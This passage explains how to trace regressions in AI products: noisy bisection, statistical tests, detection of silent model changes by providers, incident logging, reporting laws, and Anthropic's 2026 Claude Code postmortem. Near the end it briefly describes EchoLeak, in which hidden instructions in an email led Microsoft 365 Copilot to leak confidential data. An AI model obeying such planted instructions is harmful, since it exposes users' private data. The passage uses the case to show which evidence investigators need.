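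Henderson and colleagues tested the new method on 13,600 test breakages at Google. About 40% had no culprit, and on these the new method was clearly more accurate than plain bisection. Where a culprit existed, bisection was correct about 96.1% of the time and the new method about 97.5%, so most of the benefit came from recognizing false alarms. The informed prior reduced the number of test runs but did not improve accuracy.

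### How Google checked the answers

The SZZ studies relied on developers' opinions about which commit was to blame. Google checked by rerunning the tests. Its verifier rejected a proposed culprit if any of these things happened:

- The test passed at the version where Google had first seen the failure.
- The test passed at the proposed culprit.
- The test never passed at the version just before the proposed culprit.

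It rejected a verdict of "no culprit" if the test never passed at the version where the failure first appeared. The number of reruns for each check was

$$x=\left\lceil\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log f}\right\rceil$$

where *C* is the desired confidence. Google set *C* to 99.999999% and treated every flake rate as at least 10%, which gives at least eight reruns. The verifier also varied the order in which it ran the versions and repeated the checks 17 hours later. If the results depended on the time of day or on some outside service, the culprit might not be in the code at all.

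These checks are much stronger evidence than a developer's tag, but they have two weaknesses. Google took the verified answers from the output of its production system, which already used the new method. This may favour the new method in the comparison, because breakages it got wrong in production are less likely to have a verified answer. The verifier also relies on the method's assumption that a broken version never passes. If a commit raised a test's failure rate from 2% to 6%, the verifier would reject it as the culprit as soon as the test passed, so the 97.5% doesn't measure how well the method finds regressions of this kind.

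With that assumption, the shop's search will very likely rule out the true culprit. The first run on any version from 11 onwards has a 94% chance of passing, and a pass sets the culprit's probability to zero. Later results cannot raise it, because each one only multiplies that zero by another number.

### Searching with two unknown failure rates

When tests fail at random, the search must allow for passes and failures on both sides of the culprit. *Git Bayesect* (2026), an essay about a tool of the same name, uses two failure rates, *p*<sub>old</sub> before the culprit and *p*<sub>new</sub> from the culprit onwards. When a version fails, the tool multiplies each suspect's probability of being the culprit by *p*<sub>new</sub> if the suspect is that version or an earlier one, and by *p*<sub>old</sub> if it is later. When a version passes, the tool multiplies by 1 − *p*<sub>new</sub> and 1 −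 *p*<sub>old</sub> instead.

With the shop's rates and four equally likely suspects, a failure at version 2 raises the probability of suspects 1 and 2 from 25% to 37.5% each and lowers that of the other two to 12.5% each. A pass at version 2 would only lower the first two to 24.5% and raise the others to 25.5%, so canceling one failure takes about 26 passes. No single result can eliminate a suspect, so the search can recover from a misleading one.

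In practice, the shop won't know the two rates. Git bayesect represents the uncertainty about each with a Beta(α, β) distribution, where α and β act like the numbers of failures and passes seen before the search began. Beta(2, 98), for example, represents a rate of around 2%, with about as much certainty as 100 earlier runs would give. After another failure, it becomes Beta(3, 98).

For each suspect, the tool supposes that this suspect is the culprit and sorts all the results so far into those before it and those from it onwards. If one side has *y* failures and *m* passes, the probability of those results, averaged over all possible failure rates, is

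$$\frac{\mathrm{B}(\alpha+y,\ \beta+m)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the Beta function, which most statistical software can compute. The suspect's new weight is its prior probability times this fraction for each side. If α and β are both 1, every failure rate is equally likely at the start, and the fraction simplifies to *y*! *m*! / (*y* + *m* + 1)!, which is easy to work out by hand. Here is a search with three suspects:

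| Result | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Version 3 fails | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Version 1 passes | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Version 2 fails | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Version 1 passes again | 17.9% | 59.7% | 22.4% |

The first failure doesn't change the weights, because version 3 comes at or after the culprit whichever suspect is to blame. In the fourth row, if suspect 2 is the culprit, the one result before it is a pass, with probability 1/2, and the two results from it onwards are failures, with probability 1/3, which gives a product of 1/6. If suspect 1 is the culprit, all three results, two failures and a pass, come from the same failure rate, which has probability 1/12. Suspect 3 also gets 1/12, so the weights are in the ratio 1:2:1.

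Equal starting distributions for the old and new failure rates make a fall as plausible as a rise, so the search may wrongly identify a commit that made the assistant better. The shop should instead base the starting distributions on what it knows, for example by using Beta(2, 98) for the old rate and a distribution with a higher mean and wider spread for the new one.

Git bayesect next tests the version whose result would, on average, leave the least uncertainty about which change caused the problem. This accounts for failures being more informative than passes here. The tool assumes that runs are independent, that every version takes the same effort to test and that the failure rate changed only once. The last assumption fails if behaviour worsens, recovers and worsens again, as it did in Claude Code in spring 2026, or if two changes do most of their harm together.

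### How many runs it takes

Before searching at all, the shop should check that the newest version is really worse than the old one. For a comparison of two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs of each version is roughly

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, one that looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. Small differences and rare failures both make the comparison expensive:

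| Old rate | New rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 375 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 3,900 |
| 0.02% | 0.06% | 39,000 |

When a failure becomes ten times rarer, the shop needs ten times as many runs to detect the same tripling.

The shop needs fewer runs if it chooses its test conversations well. Suppose all the refund promises occur in the tenth of conversations where a customer disputes a return. If the shop tests only those, the rates become 20% and 60%, and it needs fewer than 25 runs of each version. However, a new version may fail in conversations the shop has left out.

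Stopping early also reduces the number of runs needed. In the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, the tester updates a score after each run and stops once it is high or low enough. If the shop knows a version's failure rate is either 2% or 6%, each failure multiplies the score by 3 and each pass multiplies it by 0.96. With a 5% risk of calling a good version bad and a 20% risk of calling a bad one good, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 70 runs. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 115. Both figures are well below 375 because the shop no longer has to estimate the old rate.

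Even 100 runs of an agent can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. If a complex run costs $5 to $15, testing 50 scenarios once would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's framework uses sequential tests, which cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models. It also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to decide. Unlike ordinary bisection, a Bayesian search can accommodate this verdict by treating both pass and fail as still possible.

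AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints" of how an agent works, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes. The fingerprints detected changes in 86% of cases where pass/fail results detected none. An agent can work differently without performing worse, so a changed fingerprint is only a reason to check for a regression.

### The minimum cost of a search

A full search takes more runs than one comparison. If the shop bisects its 16 changes with 375 runs at each of the four steps and another 375 on the old version as a baseline, it needs 1,875 runs. To find change 11, the shop must detect a bad version at two of the steps. With 80% power at each step, it will detect both only about 64% of the time.

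Information theory shows how much better a search could do. A perfectly reliable test can provide one bit of information, enough to halve the list of suspects. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, show that a search through a long list of *n* suspects with unreliable tests needs roughly log₂(*n*)/*C* runs. Here *C* is the most information that one run can provide on average:

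$$C=\max_q\left[H\big((1-q)p_{\text{old}}+q\,p_{\text{new}}\big)-(1-q)H(p_{\text{old}})-q\,H(p_{\text{new}})\right]$$

*H*(*p*) is the entropy, or unpredictability in bits, of a result that has probability *p*, and *q* is the share of runs on versions from the culprit onwards. For rates of 2% and 6%, *C* is about 0.0079 bits, so one run gives less than a hundredth as much information as a run of a reliable test, and halving the list of suspects takes about 126 runs. That suggests around 500 runs for 16 suspects and 1,260 for a thousand, plus some extra to be confident of the answer. The number of runs needed grows slowly with the length of the history but rises sharply as failures become rarer.

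A Bayesian search comes close to this minimum on very long lists. In Gretta and Price's simulations, with failure rates of 40% and 60%, their version needed fewer runs than simple repetition once there were more than about 1,000 suspects, and 2.3 times fewer at a billion. With 16 suspects, the shop has more to gain from good test conversations and a sensible prior than from a sophisticated algorithm.

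A prior based on past culprits can also reduce the number of versions to test. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,172 bug reports from the Linux kernel, a compiler and a database. In about half of them, the culprit was among the newest 0.69% of commits when the bug was reported. The method therefore splits the history at the point where past culprits suggest the new one is equally likely to be on either side. It needed about 26% fewer steps than ordinary bisection, but it still assumes that every test result is correct.

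### When each version must be retrained

Switching between prompts takes almost no time, so the shop can do one run on version 8, the next on version 11 and then go back. Building a version of the Linux kernel takes longer. Syzbot spent an average of 4.95 hours on each bug, 46% of it on building. If the suspected changes are to training, each intermediate version may require a new training run, which can cost far more than all the test runs combined.

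It then makes sense to test few versions and run each one many times. With 1,000 runs of each version instead of 375, the chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6% goes up from 80% to more than 99%. The extra runs take little compute compared with retraining a model because an earlier result was wrong. A prior like Gao and colleagues' also becomes more valuable, since each step it saves avoids a training run.

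A developer may be able to avoid some retraining by testing saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training. V8's tool similarly uses only builds that the team has already stored. If the failure rate jumps between two checkpoints, the developer can look at what the model was trained on in between. This won't isolate a change that was present from the start of training, such as a different mixture of data, because every checkpoint includes it.

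Retraining adds another source of randomness, because training typically begins from random numbers and processes its examples in random order. Two models trained in the same way can therefore have different failure rates. A thousand runs of one model measure its failure rate precisely, but they don't show how much of that rate is due to the training change and how much to chance. To separate the two, the developer would have to train several models with the change and several without it.

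### Testing whether a model has got worse

Developers often compare two versions on the same questions, which allows a more sensitive test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies an exact form of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two versions score differently. Let *b* be the number that only the old version gets right and *c* the number that only the new one gets right. If the new version is no worse, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either version, like a fair coin toss. The test gives the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses.

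Suppose the shop runs 250 conversations once on each version and sees 5 failures on the old version and 15 on the new. If no conversation failed on both, *b* = 15 and *c* = 5, and the probability is about 2.1%. If 4 conversations failed on both, *b* = 11 and *c* = 1, and the probability falls to about 0.3%. The totals are the same, but the evidence is stronger because less of the variation between the versions is unexplained.

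Kübler and colleagues tried this test on models that had been compressed or served in different ways, using up to 25,282 questions. Changes that should make no difference, such as moving to another type of chip or repeating the run, altered the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. The test correctly classified these changes as noise. It also gave strong evidence that one lower-memory way of storing intermediate results had made a small model worse, although accuracy fell by only 0.79 points.

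They report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger model, but the evidence for it is weaker. They applied three versions of the test and counted a drop as real if any of them gave a probability below 5%. For this model, the three results were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. When three tests are run on each of many models, a few results like these could occur by chance.

Kübler and colleagues also show how to shorten a test by removing questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, since these rarely help reveal a change. They ran one model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions on which its score never varied. This cut a set of 12,032 questions almost in half while keeping 86% to 89% of those on which the compressed versions scored differently.

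One run per question leaves some uncertainty. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix bugs, notes that McNemar's test treats each result as fixed and doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. The researchers therefore repeated some of their experiments. The shop could do the same, but if it wants to know about customers in general, it would learn more from one run of 250 different conversations than from ten runs of the same 25.

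Many companies also monitor their systems continuously, often with another language model judging each answer. Checking for a significant drop after every new answer increases the risk of a false alarm. Li (2026) found in *Who Drifted* that a common test used this way raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. If the scores do fall, the system may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter.

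In Li's solution to the first problem, the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the scores have changed. If they haven't, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. To detect a change in the judge, Li has it regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. A change to the product can't affect those answers, so any change in their scores must come from the judge.

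When Li replaced the judge with another model, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in all 60 trials. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the monitor was right in 110 of 120 trials, and in all 240 on a second task. Errors can occur because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and the alarm on those scores can go off well before the alarm on the fixed answers. An investigator comparing old and new versions can avoid this problem by saving the answers from both and grading them all with the same version of the judge.

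## Failures whose cause is not in the recorded history

SZZ and bisection search version history, so neither can find an extrinsic cause, which is one that left no change in that history. Researchers have measured how often such causes occur in ordinary software.

### Bugs that no commit introduced

*How Bugs Are Born*, by Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, traced the origins of 116 bugs in two open-source projects, the OpenStack component Nova and the search engine ElasticSearch. One ElasticSearch bug stopped users from downloading plugins from GitHub. The download code had worked for about seven months, until GitHub changed the interface it relied on. The fix altered the download code, so the SZZ algorithm would attribute the bug to the change that introduced that code, although the code was correct when it was written.

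To separate such cases from ordinary bugs, the researchers imagined a "perfect test" that can run on any past version and checks it against the requirements and outside software of its time. Working back from the fix, they looked for the first version in the unbroken run of failures. If new code in that version made the test fail, the bug is intrinsic and that commit caused it. If the code was fine but a requirement or an outside service had changed, the bug is extrinsic, and the first failing version is just the next commit after that change.

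| Origin of the bug | Nova | ElasticSearch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, culprit found | 34 | 38 | 72 |
| Intrinsic, culprit not found | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Extrinsic | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Unclear | 7 | 9 | 16 |

About 15% of the bugs were extrinsic, or 28% if all the unclear ones were too. These figures depend on judgement. Nobody can write a perfect test, so the researchers read the bug reports, review discussions and code, and judged whether each version would have passed one. They also suggest assuming that code more than two years older than the bug report was correct when written. This assumption could make an old mistake look extrinsic.

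In a larger follow-up, *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020) found a similar share. They classified 1,880 OpenStack issues that earlier researchers had treated as bugs, and judged 1,120 to be intrinsic, 212 extrinsic and 548 not bugs at all. Extrinsic bugs therefore made up 16% of the real bugs. Two raters agreed well on the quarter of the issues they both classified. The raters called a bug intrinsic unless they found evidence otherwise, so the true extrinsic share may be higher. An SZZ-based search had still flagged commits as possible causes of the extrinsic bugs. Removing those 212 bugs from the data left 561 commits no longer flagged.

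Whether a cause is extrinsic depends on whose history is searched. A provider's new safety classifier is an extrinsic change for the online shop, but the provider may have recorded it in a commit. The shop can also create extrinsic causes itself. If it shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 but leaves unchanged a prompt that mentions 30, the assistant starts giving wrong answers.

### Rerunning the last good version

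Suppose the shop's rate of forbidden refund promises rises from 2% to 6% because the provider changed the model. Bisection usually relies on the old version's earlier good result without retesting it. Every version the shop now tests runs on the changed model and fails at the higher rate. Even with enough runs to measure each rate well, the search therefore wrongly identifies the first commit after the old version as the cause.

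The shop can avoid this by rerunning the last good version before it searches. If that version failed 2% of the time in March and fails 6% now on the same conversations, documents and memories, the shop's own edits can't explain the rise. If it still fails 2% of the time, at least part of the cause is in the shop's history. Telling 2% from 6% takes several hundred runs. The shop also needs a saved copy of everything the old version used and a judge that hasn't changed since March.

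### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can also monitor the hosted model directly. An early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had labelled as different versions. A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a model name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

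A test for silent changes has to allow for answers that vary anyway. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's data, one version disagreed with itself 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore treat the problem as a comparison of two batches of answers, one old and one new. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then compare the averages:

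$$\text{distance}=\bar{k}_{\text{old,old}}+\bar{k}_{\text{new,new}}-2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

Here *k̄* is the average count, scaled to a standard size, for pairs of answers within the old batch, within the new batch or across the two. If nothing has changed, answers resemble each other as much across batches as within them, and the distance is close to zero. The tester can see how large a distance chance alone can produce by shuffling the answers between the batches many times and recalculating the distance each time.

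With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included storing the weights at lower precision and watermarking the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, against the weights Meta had published for its Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, while chance would explain fewer than one at the test's false-alarm limit of 1% per endpoint. A pass is weaker evidence that a provider has changed nothing, because Together AI passed every test even though it was one of only two providers that disclosed a change likely to affect outputs.

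Later methods need far fewer tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. The method averages these over ten requests in each batch and calculates

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{old}}-\bar{a}_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

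where *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens seen. Shuffling again shows how large *S* can get by chance.

The researchers compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Answers per batch | AUC | Yearly cost of sending each prompt once an hour |
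|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 250 | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 1,000 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probabilities | 10 | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The last two methods differ greatly in cost, but their accuracy is the same within the margin of error. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

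The researchers also checked 189 real endpoints hourly for more than four months. They counted only very large jumps as changes and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nobody knows how many were false alarms. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

### Using prompts with tied answers

The same group then found a way to work without log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model gives each token a raw score, and if two scores differ by δ, the odds between the tokens at temperature *T* are

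$$e^{\delta/T}$$

Two tokens with equal scores are equally likely at any temperature. If a small change to the model moves the scores apart by 0.01, the odds at temperature 1 become 50.25 to 49.75, which is very hard to notice. At temperature 0.001 they become about 22,000 to 1, so a prompt that used to produce either token now almost always produces the same one.

The method finds such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. A later check needs only three samples from each of five prompts, or 15 requests. Three samples from a single prompt would not be enough, because if two answers are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time. Ten samples would reduce that to 0.2%.

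On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, and a full check every hour cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature 0, cost $67 to reach 0.88. The team also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that on January 29 the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

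Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and different thresholds, so the higher rate doesn't show that silent changes have become more common. Both samples also lean towards open-weight models served by hosting companies, and the earlier study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

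Customers can't use the method in this form on models that don't let them set the temperature, such as Claude Opus 5. It would also find no ties on a server that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but there the customer could save some long answers and check whether they change.

### Why a detected change may not be the cause

An alarm shows that the outputs differ, which many kinds of change can cause. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish new weights from new infrastructure. In one of their 37 cases, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, so the provider had probably changed only how it converts tokens to text.

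The change may also have nothing to do with the failure. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much the endpoints' scores differed on a set of programming problems. A provider can therefore make a change that a sensitive test detects at once but that doesn't affect the shop's refund rate.

Timing helps to some extent. The chance that an unrelated change falls in a given two-week period is about 3% at 0.86 changes per year and about 9% at 2.4 per year. A change detected just before the refunds began would therefore be good grounds for suspicion if the shop had changed nothing itself, but weaker evidence if the shop had also edited its prompt twice and replaced half its documents in the same two weeks.

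The provider may have changed something even when the monitor detects no change. Both cheap methods look only at the start of a reply to a tiny prompt, so they could miss a classifier that acts only on certain topics, or a change that appears only in long conversations like those Kirgis and colleagues tested. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times without affecting the first token.

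A fault may also affect only some requests. The shop sees a 6% failure rate whether every request now has a 6% chance of failing, or nine in ten still have a 2% chance and the tenth goes to a faulty server where 42% fail. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) examines this kind of mixture, with a compressed model answering a growing share of requests. Its test is designed for providers that might hide a substitution by recognizing unusual test prompts and sending them to the correct model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might also randomly mix outputs from the correct model and its substitute to obscure the evidence.

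Customers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the model has open weights, they can run the published copy themselves. If the failures then disappear, the likely cause is the provider's serving software or a substituted model. If they use a model name that always points to the newest version, they can compare that version with a fixed snapshot. If the model is closed and they already use a fixed snapshot, they can do little except send the provider the evidence and ask what changed. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes by comparing larger samples of text, proposes that developers share their samples through community-run observatories. The shared samples would at least show whether other customers saw a change on the same day.

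### The minimum record

The shop can make most of these comparisons only if it saved the necessary records before the failure. For each answer, it needs the six items below, the time, and any request identifier or system fingerprint from the provider. The last column compares the six items with the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues, who ask companies to put some information in incident reports and retain the rest for investigators.

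| Item | What to save | What Ezell and colleagues ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The exact version that answered, since a general name can be redirected | The exact version, in the report |
| Full prompt | The text as the model received it, since a template omits what the harness filled in | Complete inputs, retained |
| Settings | All values in force, including defaults where the provider reveals them | Non-sensitive settings, in the report |
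| Harness version | The commit that was running | Change logs, plus the inputs and outputs of each part of the harness |
| Retrieved text | The passages themselves, since someone may edit the document later | External information given to the model, retained |
| Memory state | A copy from just before the request, since use overwrites it | No separate item; partly covered by model inputs and tool data |

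The full prompt already contains any retrieved passages and memories that reached the model. The shop should still label them and save the memory state separately, because a failure may result from a note that the harness left out. This need not take much space, since the harness can store each distinct text once and refer to it by a short identifier. Privacy is a harder problem than storage because the records contain customers' messages. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs them. Finding which passage or memory influenced an answer requires the saved text and further work.

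EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker make the assistant reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Ezell and colleagues, working from the public advisories, could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognized them and complied anyway. They say an investigator would need evidence including the email as the system read it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change logs for Copilot's defences.

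The only unavoidable gap in the shop's record is the provider's serving software. A daily check with one of the cheap methods can show when that software changed, but not what changed. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues therefore propose secure access programmes that would let investigators rerun the incident on the same model version and in the same runtime environment. This only works if the provider has kept both.

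### What reporting laws require

American state laws require much less. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours and requires much the same information. Neither law explicitly requires the report to identify the model version or the cause. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, which creates a public record of major updates but not of a reworded prompt or a faulty router.

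Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. A provider can establish this link without knowing which change made the system misbehave. The provider must then investigate, but the article doesn't list the versions or records that the investigation has to cover.

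The EU has a separate, voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, called for the chain of events behind a serious incident and "a root cause analysis", including the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. When they wrote, the EU had not explained how companies should carry out this analysis or what information to base it on. The final code of July 2025 kept the root cause analysis.

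These laws all concern severe harm, so they would not normally cover a shop's mistaken refund promises. Article 73 prohibits a provider from altering the system, before informing the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would be useful in smaller investigations too, because rolling back a bad update immediately may stop the harm but can also destroy the evidence unless someone has saved the configuration that failed.

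## Three overlapping changes in Claude Code, spring 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three separate changes, one to a setting, one to the harness and one to the prompt. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic's API did not change, so a customer like the online shop, which calls the models from its own harness, would have seen no difference.

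### How each change worked

Effort is a setting that controls how long a model reasons. Claude Code sends an effort value with each request, and in February it sent "high" by default for Opus 4.6. The model sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default on March 4. Users could switch back with a command, and Anthropic added several reminders of this, but most users stayed on medium. The change affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the company reversed it on April 7.

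The caching bug affected the same two models. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls are available in later requests. Anthropic also caches the conversation, storing the text in processed form to make the next request cheaper. If the user leaves for more than an hour, the cache expires and the next request has to process everything again. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to reduce this cost by deleting the old reasoning once when a user came back after an hour, then continuing as before.

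Because of the bug, the deletion repeated on every request for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. Suppose the model's reasoning before the user's lunch break had established that a strange-looking line of code was needed for old customer records. After lunch, the context would still show that the model had written the line, but not why, so the model might well "repair" it. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also meant that later requests no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

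Anthropic introduced the length limit because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. When it released the model on April 16, it added a line to Claude Code's prompt that allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The same line applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

### Bisecting the timeline

In this chart, each character stands for one day, and a # marks a day on which the change was active:

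```
                 Mar 1                          Apr 1          Apr 16
Medium effort    ...##################################.................
Reasoning erased .........................###############..............
Length limit     ..............................................####....
```

By Anthropic's dates, behaviour was good through March 3, bad from March 4 to April 9, good from April 10 to 15, and bad again from April 16. This violates bisection's assumption that a bug persists once introduced.

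Suppose that on April 19 an engineer has one saved version for each day, a good version from March 3, and a perfectly reliable test that fails if any of the three faults is present. Any of the 47 versions after March 3 could have introduced a fault. The first row of the table shows an ordinary search. For the other two rows, the engineer removes the fault just found from every version and searches again.

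| Search | Versions tested | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Versions as shipped | March 26, 14, 8, 5 and 4 all fail | March 4, medium effort |
| Effort set to high throughout | March 26 fails; March 14, 20, 23, 24 and 25 pass | March 26, caching bug |
| Caching bug repaired as well | March 26, April 7 and April 13 pass; April 16 fails; April 14 and 15 pass | April 16, length limit |

The ordinary search finds a change that did cause a fault, but not the failure that prompted the search. Anthropic had restored high effort by April 19, so the March 4 change can't explain why that day's version fails. The engineer could correct the effort setting and see no improvement. If the history had contained more versions from April, the first test might have fallen between April 10 and 15. That test would have passed, and the search would have correctly found the length limit but missed both earlier faults.

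Repeating the search finds all three faults in 17 tests, but the engineer has to be able to remove each one from old versions, which is easy for a setting and harder for a bug. It is simpler to test one version from every few days and look for each point where the results change. This takes more tests and can miss a short-lived fault, like the length limit, if it appears and disappears between two tested versions.

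The good interval in April may not have existed for everyone. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists high effort as restored on April 7 only for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who pay through an API key or a cloud provider. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans did not get high effort by default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until the April 22 release, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. According to the postmortem, all three problems were resolved by April 20. A Max subscriber who kept Opus 4.6 and the default effort may therefore have had no good days between March 4 and April 22. A bisection on that account would give different results from one on an Enterprise account, and the version number alone would not be enough to reproduce either.

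### Why the faults were hard to reproduce

At first Anthropic couldn't tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems.

Anthropic had announced the effort change, so nobody had to search for it. The release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* give medium effort as the new default on Opus 4.6 for Max and Team subscribers. Anthropic's tests had measured a small loss of quality, but the company underestimated how much users would mind.

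The caching bug took more than a week to find and confirm. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and employees' everyday use. The bug occurs only after a session has sat idle for an hour, so a test that runs a new session straight through never triggers it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One was a trial of message queuing that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic doesn't describe how it found the bug, but it credits users who sent in their sessions or posted examples that others could reproduce.

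Anthropic calls an idle session a corner case. Willison (2026), a software developer, disagrees in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, based on personal experience. Willison had 11 idle sessions open at the time and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones. If other heavy users work this way, the tests left out a large part of normal use.

Once it knew the cause, Anthropic tested whether its automated Code Review tool could have caught the bug by running the tool again on the pull requests (proposed code changes) responsible. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the repositories it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not. The bug involved the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only one repository could easily miss it. Anthropic is therefore adding support for more repositories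 to the tool.

This is encouraging but very limited evidence. It concerns one bug, and Anthropic reports neither the number of attempts nor the number of false alarms. The people who chose the repositories already knew where the bug was, whereas a reviewer checking every change in advance would have to work out which other repositories matter.

### A new model on the same day

The length limit's effect was hard to isolate because Anthropic made other changes on April 16. Opus 4.7 became the default model on the Max and Team Premium plans, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its summary of that week's releases. Anthropic also raised Claude Code's default effort to "xhigh", a new level above high, according to its launch announcement. Because these changes happened together, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects, a problem known as confounding.

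An outside tracker shows how misleading such a comparison could be. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code solved about 54% of coding tasks after the release of Opus 4.6 and 65% after the release of Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models, so the figures need some caution. But if they are roughly right, the new model and settings brought a gain of 11 points, which would easily hide a loss of three points, and anyone watching the total would have concluded that the release went well.

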